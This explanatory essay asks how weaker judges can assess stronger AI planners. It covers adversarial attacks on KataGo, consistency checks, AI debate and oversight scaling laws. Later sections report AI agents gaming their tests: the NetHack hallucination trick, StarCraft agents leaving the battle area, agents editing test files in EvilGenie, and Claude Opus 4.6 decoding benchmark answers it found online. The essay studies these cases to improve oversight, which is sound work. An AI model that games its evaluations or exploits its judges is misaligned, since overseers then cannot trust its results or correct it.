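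If AI matches human experts at forecasting, it may go on to become much more accurate, or both may be near the limit of what anyone can predict. Astral Codex Ten quotes a prediction by the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They think most of the remaining error is unavoidable because the events involve so much chance.

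Some results fit that view. Dominus (2026) analysed the ForecastBench questions that came with a prediction-market price. After allowing for the number of forecasters tested, no forecaster, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten the price. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) asked four leading AI models to forecast all 104 matches. The models chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches, and none was more accurate than the betting market. However, markets combine information from many people and increasingly from AI, so failing to beat them does not prove that better forecasts are impossible.

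AI systems caught up with the professionals only recently, so there has been little time to see whether they will pull ahead. Astral Codex Ten predicts this will be clear within about two years.

### From forecasts over months to plans over years

These comparisons provide little evidence about forecasting events years away. In the spring 2026 tournament, bots made forecasts between January and mid-April about events that Metaculus could settle by the end of May. The longest possible forecast therefore covered less than five months, and many must have covered much less.

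Long-range forecasts are easy to make but take years to check. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems whether colds would become half as common in the United States by 2040. One gave a 7% chance and the other 8.8%, while a human superforecaster said 5–10%. Their agreement is reassuring only if they don't share a mistake, and nobody can check the forecasts against the outcome until 2040.

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes an earlier study by Tetlock, in which experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein attributed this to the world being hard to predict rather than to any failing of the experts, since history can depend on something as small as whether Hitler, Stalin and Mao were conceived as boys or girls. If they are right, AI will not be much better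 at such forecasts.

The consequences of a surprising event may be much easier to foresee than the event itself. Tetlock had no evidence that superforecasters could have predicted the attacks of 11 September 2001, but he thought they could have forecast, once the attacks had happened, whether the Taliban would hand over Osama bin Laden. A planner using this approach would make new forecasts after every surprise, each covering only the next few months. The recent results suggest that AI systems can already make such short-term forecasts about as well as human experts.

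AI systems can also make such forecasts much more cheaply. The 7% forecast about colds drew on 212 sources, took five minutes and cost $8, whereas a team of superforecasters might take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. At $8 each, a planner could compare 1,000 possible next steps for $8,000 and repeat the comparison whenever circumstances changed. The planner's opponents could buy the same forecasts, but they would have to know which steps to ask about.

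## How a weaker judge can assess a stronger planner

People who receive a ten-year plan from a more capable AI system must decide whether to follow it long before they can see how it turns out. They could look at the system's past results, have a weaker program score its decisions one at a time, check its answers for contradictions, or ask it what it would do in particular circumstances. Researchers have tried all of these methods on game-playing programs or language models, so there is some evidence about when each one works.

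### What a winning record shows

Judging a planner by its past results requires the least skill. Someone who barely knows the rules of Go can see from a list of wins and losses that KataGo, the superhuman program that Shin and colleagues used to score professionals' moves, is extremely strong. But the list, like a rating, does not show why a player won, and it covers only the opponents the player has met.

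Elo ratings extend the record to players who have never met, by assuming that one number can describe each player's strength. If A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, the formula predicts that A will beat C even more often. That prediction fails when results are circular, or non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors, where paper beats rock and rock beats scissors, but scissors beats paper.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found such a circle that includes KataGo, although many researchers had expected circles to be rare among very strong Go players. They trained a program that lost to amateurs but beat KataGo in 97.3% of 1,000 games, while KataGo was searching enough positions to be much stronger than any human.

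By the Elo formula, a player who scores 97.3% against an opponent is about 620 points stronger. Someone who saw only those 1,000 games would therefore rate the attacker far above every human professional and badly overestimate how it would do against an amateur.

### How the attack on KataGo works

KataGo learned by playing against itself, while Wang and colleagues trained their attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo. Whenever the attacker's search reached a position where it was KataGo's turn, the search used KataGo's own neural network to predict the reply. The Leela odds programs exploit people in a similar way, but they have to rely on imitations of their opponents.

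The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules for computer Go, KataGo earned nothing for territory that still had enemy stones in it. The trick worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

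Another attacker, trained against the repaired version, found a different weakness. The attacker places a group of stones that KataGo surrounds with a ring, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo misses many chances to save the ring, and the attacker captures all of it at once. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

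More search helped KataGo, but not enough.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games played | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last row is based on only 50 games, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 84%. Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move even on a powerful home computer, so few people could use this much search as a defence.

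One of the researchers, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, learned the attack by studying the program's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the attack against several other leading Go programs.

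Go players had studied and played against KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had used this attack before their program found it. The attack was not hard to understand, and once people had seen it, they could both carry it out and defend against it. Despite its overall strength, KataGo made a mistake that an amateur would avoid, and its results against normal opponents had not revealed this weakness.

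### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon lost almost every game, but it began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved KataGo.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In one, they alternated nine times between training KataGo to beat the latest attacker and training the attacker to beat the latest KataGo. In the other, they used a transformer in place of KataGo's usual kind of neural network. The usual kind combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, while a transformer can relate distant points directly. Here is how new attackers did against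 each defence.

| Defence | Positions searched per move by the defender | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared positions, up to May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Prepared positions, up to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Prepared positions, up to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

All these attacks used some version of the ring. Against the December 2023 version, the researchers also found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. That attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions, but did less well against deeper searches. The ring attack also did less well when KataGo searched more. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the program that won 65% of games against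 the December version won only 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions.

The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a newly trained attacker won 81% of games against a 512-position search but only 4% against a 4,096-position search. The defended program also beat nearly all the earlier attackers. Training against a known attack therefore worked well, but the protection did not carry over to slightly different rings, which people find no harder to handle than the original.

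According to KataGo's creator, David Wu, the program has learned rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups of stones but fail for groups that form a loop. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, a March 2026 interview, he said KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the loop positions it used to get wrong. But he called the underlying problem "still unsolved", because there are an enormous number of variations and the network still misjudges some of them. People usually understand how loops work after a few examples.

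Better networks may reduce the problem further. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues combined the two kinds of network and cut the attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24%. They measured this on only 24 existing games, not against an attacker trained to beat the new network. KataGo also released a transformer network in summer 2026. AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights in its notice *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. That is encouraging, but an opponent who searches for misreadings is a harder test.

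KataGo also lost a match to more conventional play in July 2026. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favor, according to the Chinese news report *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网, 2026). In the deciding game he avoided fights, built secure territory and won by 11.5 points. Few in the Go world had expected him to win, because KataGo had overwhelmed other professionals at the same handicap.

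KataGo's developers say on their training website that the ratings may be slightly inflated because the networks play only one another, and that they include a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects. Variety helps, but the networks all learned in similar ways and may share a weakness that none of them exploits. A judge who relies on results would learn more by also paying someone to look for a way to beat the planner.

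### Scoring moves with a weaker engine

Scoring each move gives a judge more information than the final result does. In *Computer Analysis of World Chess Champions* (2006), the computer scientists Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko used the chess engine Crafty to assess the champions' play in title matches. For each position, Crafty estimated how much worse the champion's move was than the move it rated highest. José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, had the smallest average difference.

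Critics objected that Crafty was a weaker player than the champions it was used to rank. Guid and Bratko responded in later papers by repeating the analysis with different search depths and other engines, and the order of the players remained much the same.

Guid, Pérez and Bratko (2008) give a simple explanation in *How Trustworthy is CRAFTY's Analysis of World Chess Champions?* Suppose player A finds the best move 90% of the time, B 80% and C 70%. The engine finds it only 70% of the time, and each position has ten inferior moves, which the players and the engine are equally likely to choose when they go wrong. A player who finds the best move with probability p will agree with the engine with probability

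0.7 × p + 0.3 × (1 − p) / 10

The first term covers positions where both find the best move, and the second covers positions where they happen to make the same mistake.

| Player | Finds the best move | Agrees with the engine |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 63.3% |
| B | 80% | 56.6% |
| C | 70% | 49.9% |

The engine greatly underestimates all three players but ranks them in the right order. It is no better than C, but its mistakes reduce each player's credit by about the same proportion.

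The same idea applies when the engine measures the size of each error:

measured error = true error + judge's bias + noise

Bias is the average amount by which the judge overstates a player's errors, and noise is the random variation around that average. Suppose two players' moves lose an average of 10 and 14 hundredths of a pawn. If the judge's bias is 6 for both, their measured errors will be about 16 and 20, which preserves their order. Random noise of 40 per move shrinks to 40/√1,600 = 1 when averaged over 1,600 moves, so it is unlikely to reverse the ranking. More games reduce the noise but not the bias, which cancels only if it is similar for both players.

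### When the judge's mistakes favour one player

Suppose, as an invented example, that deep sacrifices make up 10% of the first player's moves and 1% of the second's. Each is the best move on the board, but the engine cannot detect why it works and gives it a penalty of 100. The engine scores every other move correctly.

| | Deep player | Conventional player |
|---|---|---|
| True average error | 5 | 10 |
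| Bias from misjudged sacrifices | 10% × 100 = 10 | 1% × 100 = 1 |
| Measured average error | 15 | 11 |

The deep player is twice as accurate but looks worse to the judge, and another thousand games would only make the judge more confident in the wrong ranking. Standard chess engines make a milder version of this mistake when they mark some of Leela's best moves in odds chess as errors.

The risk grows with the gap between planner and judge. A slightly stronger planner will mostly choose as the judge would, and its few unfamiliar choices will affect its average only a little, but a much stronger planner may owe most of its advantage to choices the judge would never make.

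An agent can also score well by resembling the judge. In Guid, Pérez and Bratko's example, a perfect player would agree with the judging engine 70% of the time, whereas a copy of the engine would agree with it every time. Training a program to score higher with this judge would therefore train it to imitate the judge's mistakes.

The games against the ring attack show that even a superhuman judge can have a blind spot. If KataGo had scored those games move by move, it would have rated most of its own moves as good while its ring was in danger of capture, because it predicted a win almost until the end. A moderately good amateur might have scored them more accurately. A judge needs to recognize the specific features that decide the game, and overall strength does not guarantee that.

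People can check for this problem by repeating the scoring with a stronger judge, or with one that learned in a different way. If the ranking changes, at least one judge has a bias that favours one of the players. If it stays the same, as it mostly did for the chess champions, the ranking is more trustworthy, though all the judges could share a bias.

### Looking for contradictions

A judge who cannot tell whether an answer is right may still be able to tell that two answers contradict each other. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, a judge who knows nothing about football tactics can see that at least one forecast is wrong, because a team must get through the group stage to win the tournament.

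Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr turned this idea into a general test in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They ask a model a set of questions whose correct answers are unknown but must be related in a known way, then check whether the model's answers are related in that way.

They applied four such checks to Leela Chess Zero, whose evaluations of positions run from −1 to 1:

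- **Forced move.** If a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after it.
- **Recommended move.** The evaluation should also stay about the same after the player makes the move that Leela considers best.
- **Mirrored position.** If White and Black exchange positions, the evaluation for the player to move should not change.
- **Rotated board.** In positions without pawns or castling, turning or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game.

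The researchers tested 200,000 positions for the rotated board and 400,000 for each of the other checks. Leela searched 400 positions for each evaluation. The table shows how often the evaluation changed by more than a given amount.

| Check | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
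| Mirrored position | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some were serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate for Black fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate. A beginner who couldn't find the better move could still see from the two numbers that something had gone wrong.

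Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also tried choosing positions with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered them to make the contradictions larger. On the rotated-board check, it found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling. A planner that passes a test on random positions may therefore still fail when someone searches for its weaknesses, as KataGo did.

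### Contradictory forecasts

The researchers then tested whether forecasts by two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, were consistent. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 100%, and rewording a question should not change the answer. The forecast men's 100-metre world record should never be slower in a later year.

The hardest check used Bayes' rule, which connects the probabilities of two events, A and B:

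P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A)

The chance that A and B both happen equals the chance of A times the chance of B if A happens. It also equals the chance of B times the chance of A if B happens. Say a model gives A a 40% chance, B a 50% chance, and A a 60% chance if B happens. The chance of both is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, so B must have a 0.3 / 0.4 = 75% chance if A happens. If the model instead gives B a 30% chance if A happens, its estimates also imply that the chance of both is 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%, which contradicts the 30% above.

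Fluri and colleagues scored each contradiction from 0 to 1 and called it strong if the score was above 0.2.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Reworded question | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Change over the years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last row looks worse partly because of how the researchers scored it. For Bayes' rule, they took the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of just over 4 percentage points counts as strong (√0.04 = 0.2). For an event and its opposite, the two probabilities have to add up to more than 120% or less than 80%. Both models are also much older than the systems that now match professional forecasters, so these rates are weak evidence about current AI.

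A more lasting result came from trying to fix the contradictions. The researchers told GPT-4 to write the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations of that check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and violations of Bayes' rule did not improve. Some of this could be chance, but it suggests that developers can make a model pass the checks they know about without making it more coherent in general.

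Even perfect consistency would not show that a forecaster is accurate. A program that answers "50%" to every question about probability passes the checks on opposites, rewording and Bayes' rule, but its answers carry no information. A chess program that evaluates every position as a draw passes all four chess checks. A consistent liar could pass too. The checks can reveal that a planner has made a mistake, though not which of its answers is wrong. Passing them is much weaker evidence that the answers are right.

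Contradictions in a planner's own evaluations can sometimes expose a blind spot that nobody has described. A correct evaluation already assumes the opponent's best replies, so it should not collapse after a player has made the best moves available. KataGo's evaluation did collapse, from near-certain victory to defeat, and anyone could have noticed this without understanding the ring of stones. But somebody first had to steer a game into such a position, and by the time the evaluation changed, it was too late to save that game.

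### Questioning a claimed win

Suppose a chess program reports that White can force checkmate within 20 moves, and the judge is a beginner who knows only the rules. With 30 legal replies at each of Black's 19 turns, there are about 10^28 sequences of replies, far too many to check. The beginner can still test the claim by choosing Black's replies one at a time and having the program produce White's next move after each, until White either gives checkmate or has used all 20 moves.

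A single failure by the program shows that its claim was false, but a success doesn't prove the claim, because the beginner may have chosen poor replies. Suppose Black can escape only by finding the one right reply out of 30 on three separate moves. Someone choosing at random would find all three about once in 27,000 attempts.

The judge would do much better if a strong player chose the replies. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed AI debate, which is based on this idea, in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge, and each tries to expose the other's mistakes. As in the chess example, the debate follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, and the judge has to assess only the end of that path.

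Their theoretical result compares the problems a judge with limited time can settle with and without a debate. A judge who is given a solution can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions, like a completed sudoku, are quick to check. A judge who watches a debate between perfect players can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes many questions about who can force a win in a game of limited length. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE contains far more problems than NP, but nobody has proved it.

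The same paper tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could see only six pixels of each picture. It identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. Its accuracy was 88.9% when two debaters who could see the whole picture took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one.

The theorem assumes perfect debaters, but real ones may be unable to find the mistake in a false argument. Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe this difficulty in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*. For example, an argument might have 100 steps, one of them wrong, with neither debater able to tell which. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to show the judge where the error is. A judge who examined five steps at random would have a 5% chance of finding it.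 Rejecting every argument of this length would not help, because that would also exclude the sound ones.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose rules under which an honest debater can win with about as much computation as a dishonest one. Their proof requires that small errors in the probabilities of individual steps not change the answer too much. Some long arguments meet this condition, but a plan that fails if any one step fails may not.

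### How judges do as the gap grows

Debate has given encouraging results in experiments with language models where the judge lacks information. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without help. Weaker language models acting as judges were right 76% and 48% of the time.

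Judging debaters who have read a story that the judge has not is different from judging a more capable mind, because the judge could understand the story if they read it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared the two situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. On other tasks, where the debaters' only advantage was that they were stronger models, debate sometimes but not always did better than letting the judge answer alone.

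Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the capability gap more directly in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to oversee the other, and fitted curves relating each side's success to its general ability. They also calculated how often oversight would succeed if people used a chain of models, in which each trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. These are their estimates for a system 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer.

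| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Finding a hidden backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The overseer's chances fall further as the system it oversees gets stronger. Debate was by far the most favourable of the four games, but the overseer would still fail almost half the time. The numbers depend on the design of the games and on curves fitted to the models then available, so they are not forecasts for any real system. They suggest that the kind of task matters as much as the size of the capability gap.

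A win in a debate, like a win in Go, shows only that one system beat another, in this case in front of a particular judge. A debater that has practised against that judge might win by exploiting a weakness in the judge's reasoning, as the attacker exploited a weakness in KataGo's play. An agent under test may also cheat in other ways.

### Judging a plan that takes years

In Barak and Edelman's thought experiment, an AI chief executive proposes a ten-year strategy that has no short justification. What could the board of directors find out before agreeing to it?

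The board could ask for the system's record, but it will include few completed ten-year plans. Even a system that had run 20 companies for a decade would have only 20 results, all from a period when competitors were still learning how it behaved. It might have thousands of results from shorter tasks, but those would not establish that it can plan well over ten years.

A weaker AI adviser could score each decision in the strategy separately, such as a new product or factory. This would catch ordinary mistakes and might work well for ranking conventional plans. But the board is considering an unusual strategy because it hopes to gain from steps that other advisers would reject, and the score is least reliable for those steps.

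Contradictions are easier to look for, because the board can start on the first day. If the system gives a 60% chance that the company will be independent in ten years, and a 70% chance that it will be both independent and twice as profitable by then, the directors know that at least one figure is wrong. But Fluri and colleagues point out that some forecasts affect what they predict. A strategy's chance of success may depend on whether the board believes the forecast and pays for the strategy, so two different forecasts could each be right if people acted on it.

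The directors would learn the most about how the plan is meant to work by asking questions. They could ask what the company would do if its main supplier failed or a rival halved its prices, and have a second AI system choose the most difficult cases. They could check some answers immediately, for example against the terms of a contract or the capacity of a factory. Other answers would depend on another forecast. A beginner who questions a chess program eventually sees whether there is checkmate, but after a long exchange the directors may still find two capable systems disagreeing about what customers will want in eight years.

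The directors could then ask for a trial in one region, which would produce a result within a year or two. This would be a fair test of many strategies, but a poor one for a strategy that loses money until the company is large enough to dominate its market, because the trial would fail whether or not the full plan was good.

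## How undetected exploits distort tests of planning

Suppose the directors try out the AI chief executive's strategy in one region, and sales there double within a year. The strategy may be good, or the region may just have had a good year. The system may also have exploited a flaw in how the company measures sales, for example by shipping goods that customers return after the accounts close. Nobody can tell from the score alone whether a surprising success in a test of planning came from a better plan, luck or an exploit.

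Luck is the easiest explanation to rule out, because lucky results seldom repeat. Imagine 20 agents each attempt ten tasks, with a 50% chance of success at every task. Any one agent has only about a 5.5% chance of succeeding at eight or more, but the chance that at least one of the 20 will do so is about two in three. If that agent takes the test again, it will probably score about five. Repeating the test does not help distinguish a better plan from an exploit, since both usually keep working.

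An exploit that the people judging the result have not noticed is easy to mistake for good planning. A more capable agent searches more widely, so it is more likely to find both good plans and exploits. An observer who knows only that an agent has become more capable therefore cannot tell whether its latest success came from a good plan or an exploit. NIST warns that training models by rewarding success can lead to reward hacking unless developers design the tasks carefully.

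### Genuine results that looked like mistakes

Some spectators thought that Move 37 was an operator's mistake, and physicists had a similar experience with a program that designs experiments. Dharna and colleagues report that Mario Krenn wrote the program in 2014 to find new ways of entangling photons, which means linking them so that measurements of one match measurements of another. The program assembled virtual laboratory equipment and calculated the results. Krenn allowed it two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons that matched in one of three colours. He assumed that the most complex result possible would have 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions, one for each combination of colours. A week later, the program had found a result with 10 dimensions.

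The tenth dimension was genuine, although a bug in the simulation could have explained it. Krenn and his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, needed several days of discussion to work out how it arose. The program had arranged the light paths so that all four photons came from one crystal or all four from the other, with both possibilities existing at once. The choice of crystal supplied the extra dimension. The program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that Krenn did not know and that nobody had connected with this kind of entanglement.

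In another case, researchers trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders learned to lock themselves into shelters. The seekers then learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter. Surfing worked only because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when their feet were off the ground.

Both programs broke a limit that their designers had taken for granted, and a spectator might have found the surfing easier to believe than the tenth dimension. But only the surfing depended on something false about the world, since no real child could move a box by standing on it. Krenn's program relied on quantum mechanics, which real photons obey.

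### Fixing the flaw and repeating the test

Researchers who suspect that a success depends on a flaw can fix the flaw, run the test again and see whether the advantage survives. Rerunning the same agent without further training shows whether its original plan needed the flaw. Retraining the agent first shows whether it can find another plan that works. An agent could fail without retraining but succeed after it. Three cases from Dharna and colleagues show how much the results can vary.

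The first example comes from NetHack, a 1987 computer game in which the player explores a maze of underground levels full of monsters. In *Motif* (2023), Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. Earlier methods had made no real progress on this task without human demonstrations. The researchers used a language model to judge which of the game's messages looked like signs of progress, and gave the agent extra reward for producing them.

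The agent succeeded in about 30% of attempts according to the original paper, or 40% according to Dharna and colleagues. But when the researchers examined its games, they saw that it almost never left the first level. It waited for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate the body, which makes the player hallucinate. A hallucinating player sees each monster keep changing into other creatures. The agent then stayed near a monster without attacking it until the monster looked like the Oracle. The scoring program checked only whether something that looked like the Oracle was nearby, so it recorded a success.

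The researchers repaired the task by counting a success only if the agent was not hallucinating. *Motif* reports that the method still did well on the repaired task, though its success rate was lower. So part of the original advantage had come from the flaw, but the method could also produce agents that found the real Oracle. In another experiment, the researchers slightly reworded their instructions to the language model, and the resulting agent learned to go down and look for the Oracle even though the flaw remained.

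The second case involves small battles in StarCraft II, the game that AlphaStar played. The researchers asked a team of agents, each controlling one soldier, to defeat an enemy team. The agents' rewards rose steadily, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When they watched the battles, they saw the soldiers running out of the area where the agents controlled them. The game's fairly competent built-in AI then took over the soldiers and won.

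The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer step in. Dharna and colleagues do not give the agents' results after this repair, but the earlier victories were not evidence of skill in battle, because another program had done the fighting. The same set of battles had a second flaw. Agents earned reward for damaging enemies, and some enemy soldiers have shields that recharge. Agents learned to wait for the shields to recover and then damage them again instead of finishing these enemies off.

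The third case took place in a real machine, a tokamak. This is an experimental fusion reactor that uses magnetic coils to hold extremely hot gas, called plasma, in place. DeepMind worked with the Swiss Plasma Center to train an agent to control the coils. The first successful agent kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible for this kind of controller. But it used coils that were there for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the agent had found a new strategy, but asked the team never to use it again in case it broke the reactor.

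The team removed those coils from the agent's options and retrained it. The new agent also controlled the plasma, so this ability did not depend on the original plan. Unlike in the other two cases, the first success was real. The plasma was stable, whereas the NetHack agent had not found the Oracle. The flaw was that nobody had told the agent to avoid straining the machine, a requirement any engineer would have taken for granted.

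Repairing a test can lower an agent's score by making the task harder as well as by blocking an exploit, so a lower score does not always mean that the agent had been cheating. In the TasteVal study of research planning, for example, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency roughly halved when it could no longer see how its work would be scored. Hiding this could have removed a chance to exploit the scoring, but it also took away information that an honest researcher would use.

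### Flaws that nobody has identified

People can repair only the flaws they know about in a test, so a success that survives one repair may still depend on a different flaw. In the first version of the hide-and-seek playground, which had no edge, the hiders picked up a wall, held it in front of themselves and ran away forever. After the researchers added an edge, the seekers discovered surfing, and the hiders discovered that a ramp pushed into a corner at the right angle would go through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

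When nobody knows what the flaw in a test might be, it helps to try the plan in a second test that different people built in a different way. A plan that depends on a bug in one simulator will probably fail in another. For example, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom. The agent learned to move so that the monsters never fired at it, or so that their fireballs went out as they formed, neither of which can happen in the real game. The researchers reported that such a plan looks good in the imitation but will fail in the real game. Anyone could discover this by trying the plan in the real game, without knowing which part of the network was wrong.

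A milder version of this idea is to keep part of the test secret. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave AI agents programming problems in a setting where cheating was easy. An agent could open and edit the file of test cases, so it could write a program that just stored the right answers. They therefore held back 30% of each problem's cases, up to ten, without telling the agents. If a problem had 20 cases, a program that stored the answers to the 14 visible ones would pass those but almost certainly fail the six hidden ones.

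Hidden test cases are good at catching stored answers, but they can miss other problems. If they resemble the visible cases too closely, both sets may have the same gap. A program could also pass every case without cheating even though the cases omit something important, as the tokamak agent's instructions did.

### The skill needed to find an exploit

The StarCraft agents' trick took almost no planning, since they only had to walk out of the battle area. The NetHack agent, by contrast, had to survive for thousands of turns until a yellow mold appeared, kill it, eat it, and then avoid attacking another monster that might be attacking it. Agents that learned only from the reward for finding the Oracle never discovered this trick. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that the additional reward from the language model taught the agent to survive, which then let it exploit the scoring. Dharna and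 colleagues conclude that a test can seem sound for years and then fail when a better agent takes it.

Some recent exploits also required considerable reasoning. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), Anthropic found in March that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the answers on the internet and decoded them. Doing this shows ingenuity, but not in the skill the benchmark is meant to test.

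An exploit is therefore not always a sign of poor planning. Whether it should count as a success depends on what people want to learn. The hallucination trick is no evidence that an agent can explore a dungeon, but it is quite good evidence that the agent can carry out a long sequence of steps towards a reward. The same is true of the KataGo attacker, which had to build its ring over much of a game.

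It also matters whether the flaw exists outside the test. Breaking into a website through a flaw in PHP is a legitimate success, because the flaw is in the real software. If a simulated website has a flaw that no real website shares, exploiting it is weak evidence of what the agent could do to a real one. For anyone worried about AI systems getting around safeguards, exploits of flaws in real software are among the most important successes to count.

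### Estimating how many exploits people have missed

Suppose an agent succeeds at 60 tasks and reviewers flag 12 of the successes as exploits. The other 48 look clean. How many of them are genuine depends on the detection rate, which is the share of all exploits that the reviewers catch. If every flag is correct, then

total exploits = flagged exploits / detection rate

If the 12 detected exploits are 80% of the total, there were 12 / 0.8 = 15 exploits, so 3 of the clean-looking successes are exploits too. If they are only 30% of the total, there were 12 / 0.3 = 40 exploits, and 28 of the clean-looking successes are exploits.

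| Detection rate | Exploits in total | Exploits among the 48 clean-looking successes | Genuine successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15 | 3 | 45 |
| 50% | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| 30% | 40 | 28 | 20 |

The reviewers see 60 successes and 12 flags in every row. Unless they know their detection rate, they cannot tell whether three-quarters of the successes were genuine or only a third.

Undetected exploits can reverse a comparison between two agents. Suppose an older agent had 40 successes and a new agent had 60 on the same tasks. Reviewers flagged a fifth of each agent's successes as exploits, 8 for the old agent and 12 for the new one. The number of unflagged successes rose from 32 to 48, so the new agent seems 50% better. But suppose the reviewers caught 80% of the old agent's exploits and only 30% of the new agent's, because the new agent's were subtler. Then the old agent had 8 / 0.8 = 10 exploits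 and 30 genuine successes, and the new agent had 12 / 0.3 = 40 exploits and 20 genuine successes, a decline of a third.

According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) thinks more capable models could find ways of cheating that are harder to spot and do more harm when they work, even if the models cheat no more often.

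Researchers can estimate a detection rate by testing the detector on known exploits. AISI did this with a language model that checks the full record of an agent's reasoning and actions for cheating. AISI ran the model on examples of cheating that people had found by hand, to see how many it missed.

Such estimates are rough when there are few examples. If a detector catches 16 of 20 known exploits, its measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. In the example above, that would mean between 1 and 9 undetected exploits instead of exactly 3. The estimates are also biased, because the known examples are all ones that somebody noticed. A detector will probably do worse on exploits that nobody has noticed, so the true number is likely higher than the estimate. AISI therefore presents its figures for cheating as lower bounds.

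Another approach is to plant exploitable flaws deliberately, as *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does in a well-known set of programming and computer tasks. A program can then automatically detect whenever an agent uses one. This gives a dependable count of how often agents exploit the planted flaws, without relying on human reviewers or language models, both of which can be unreliable. The count cannot include exploits of flaws that the designers left in by accident.

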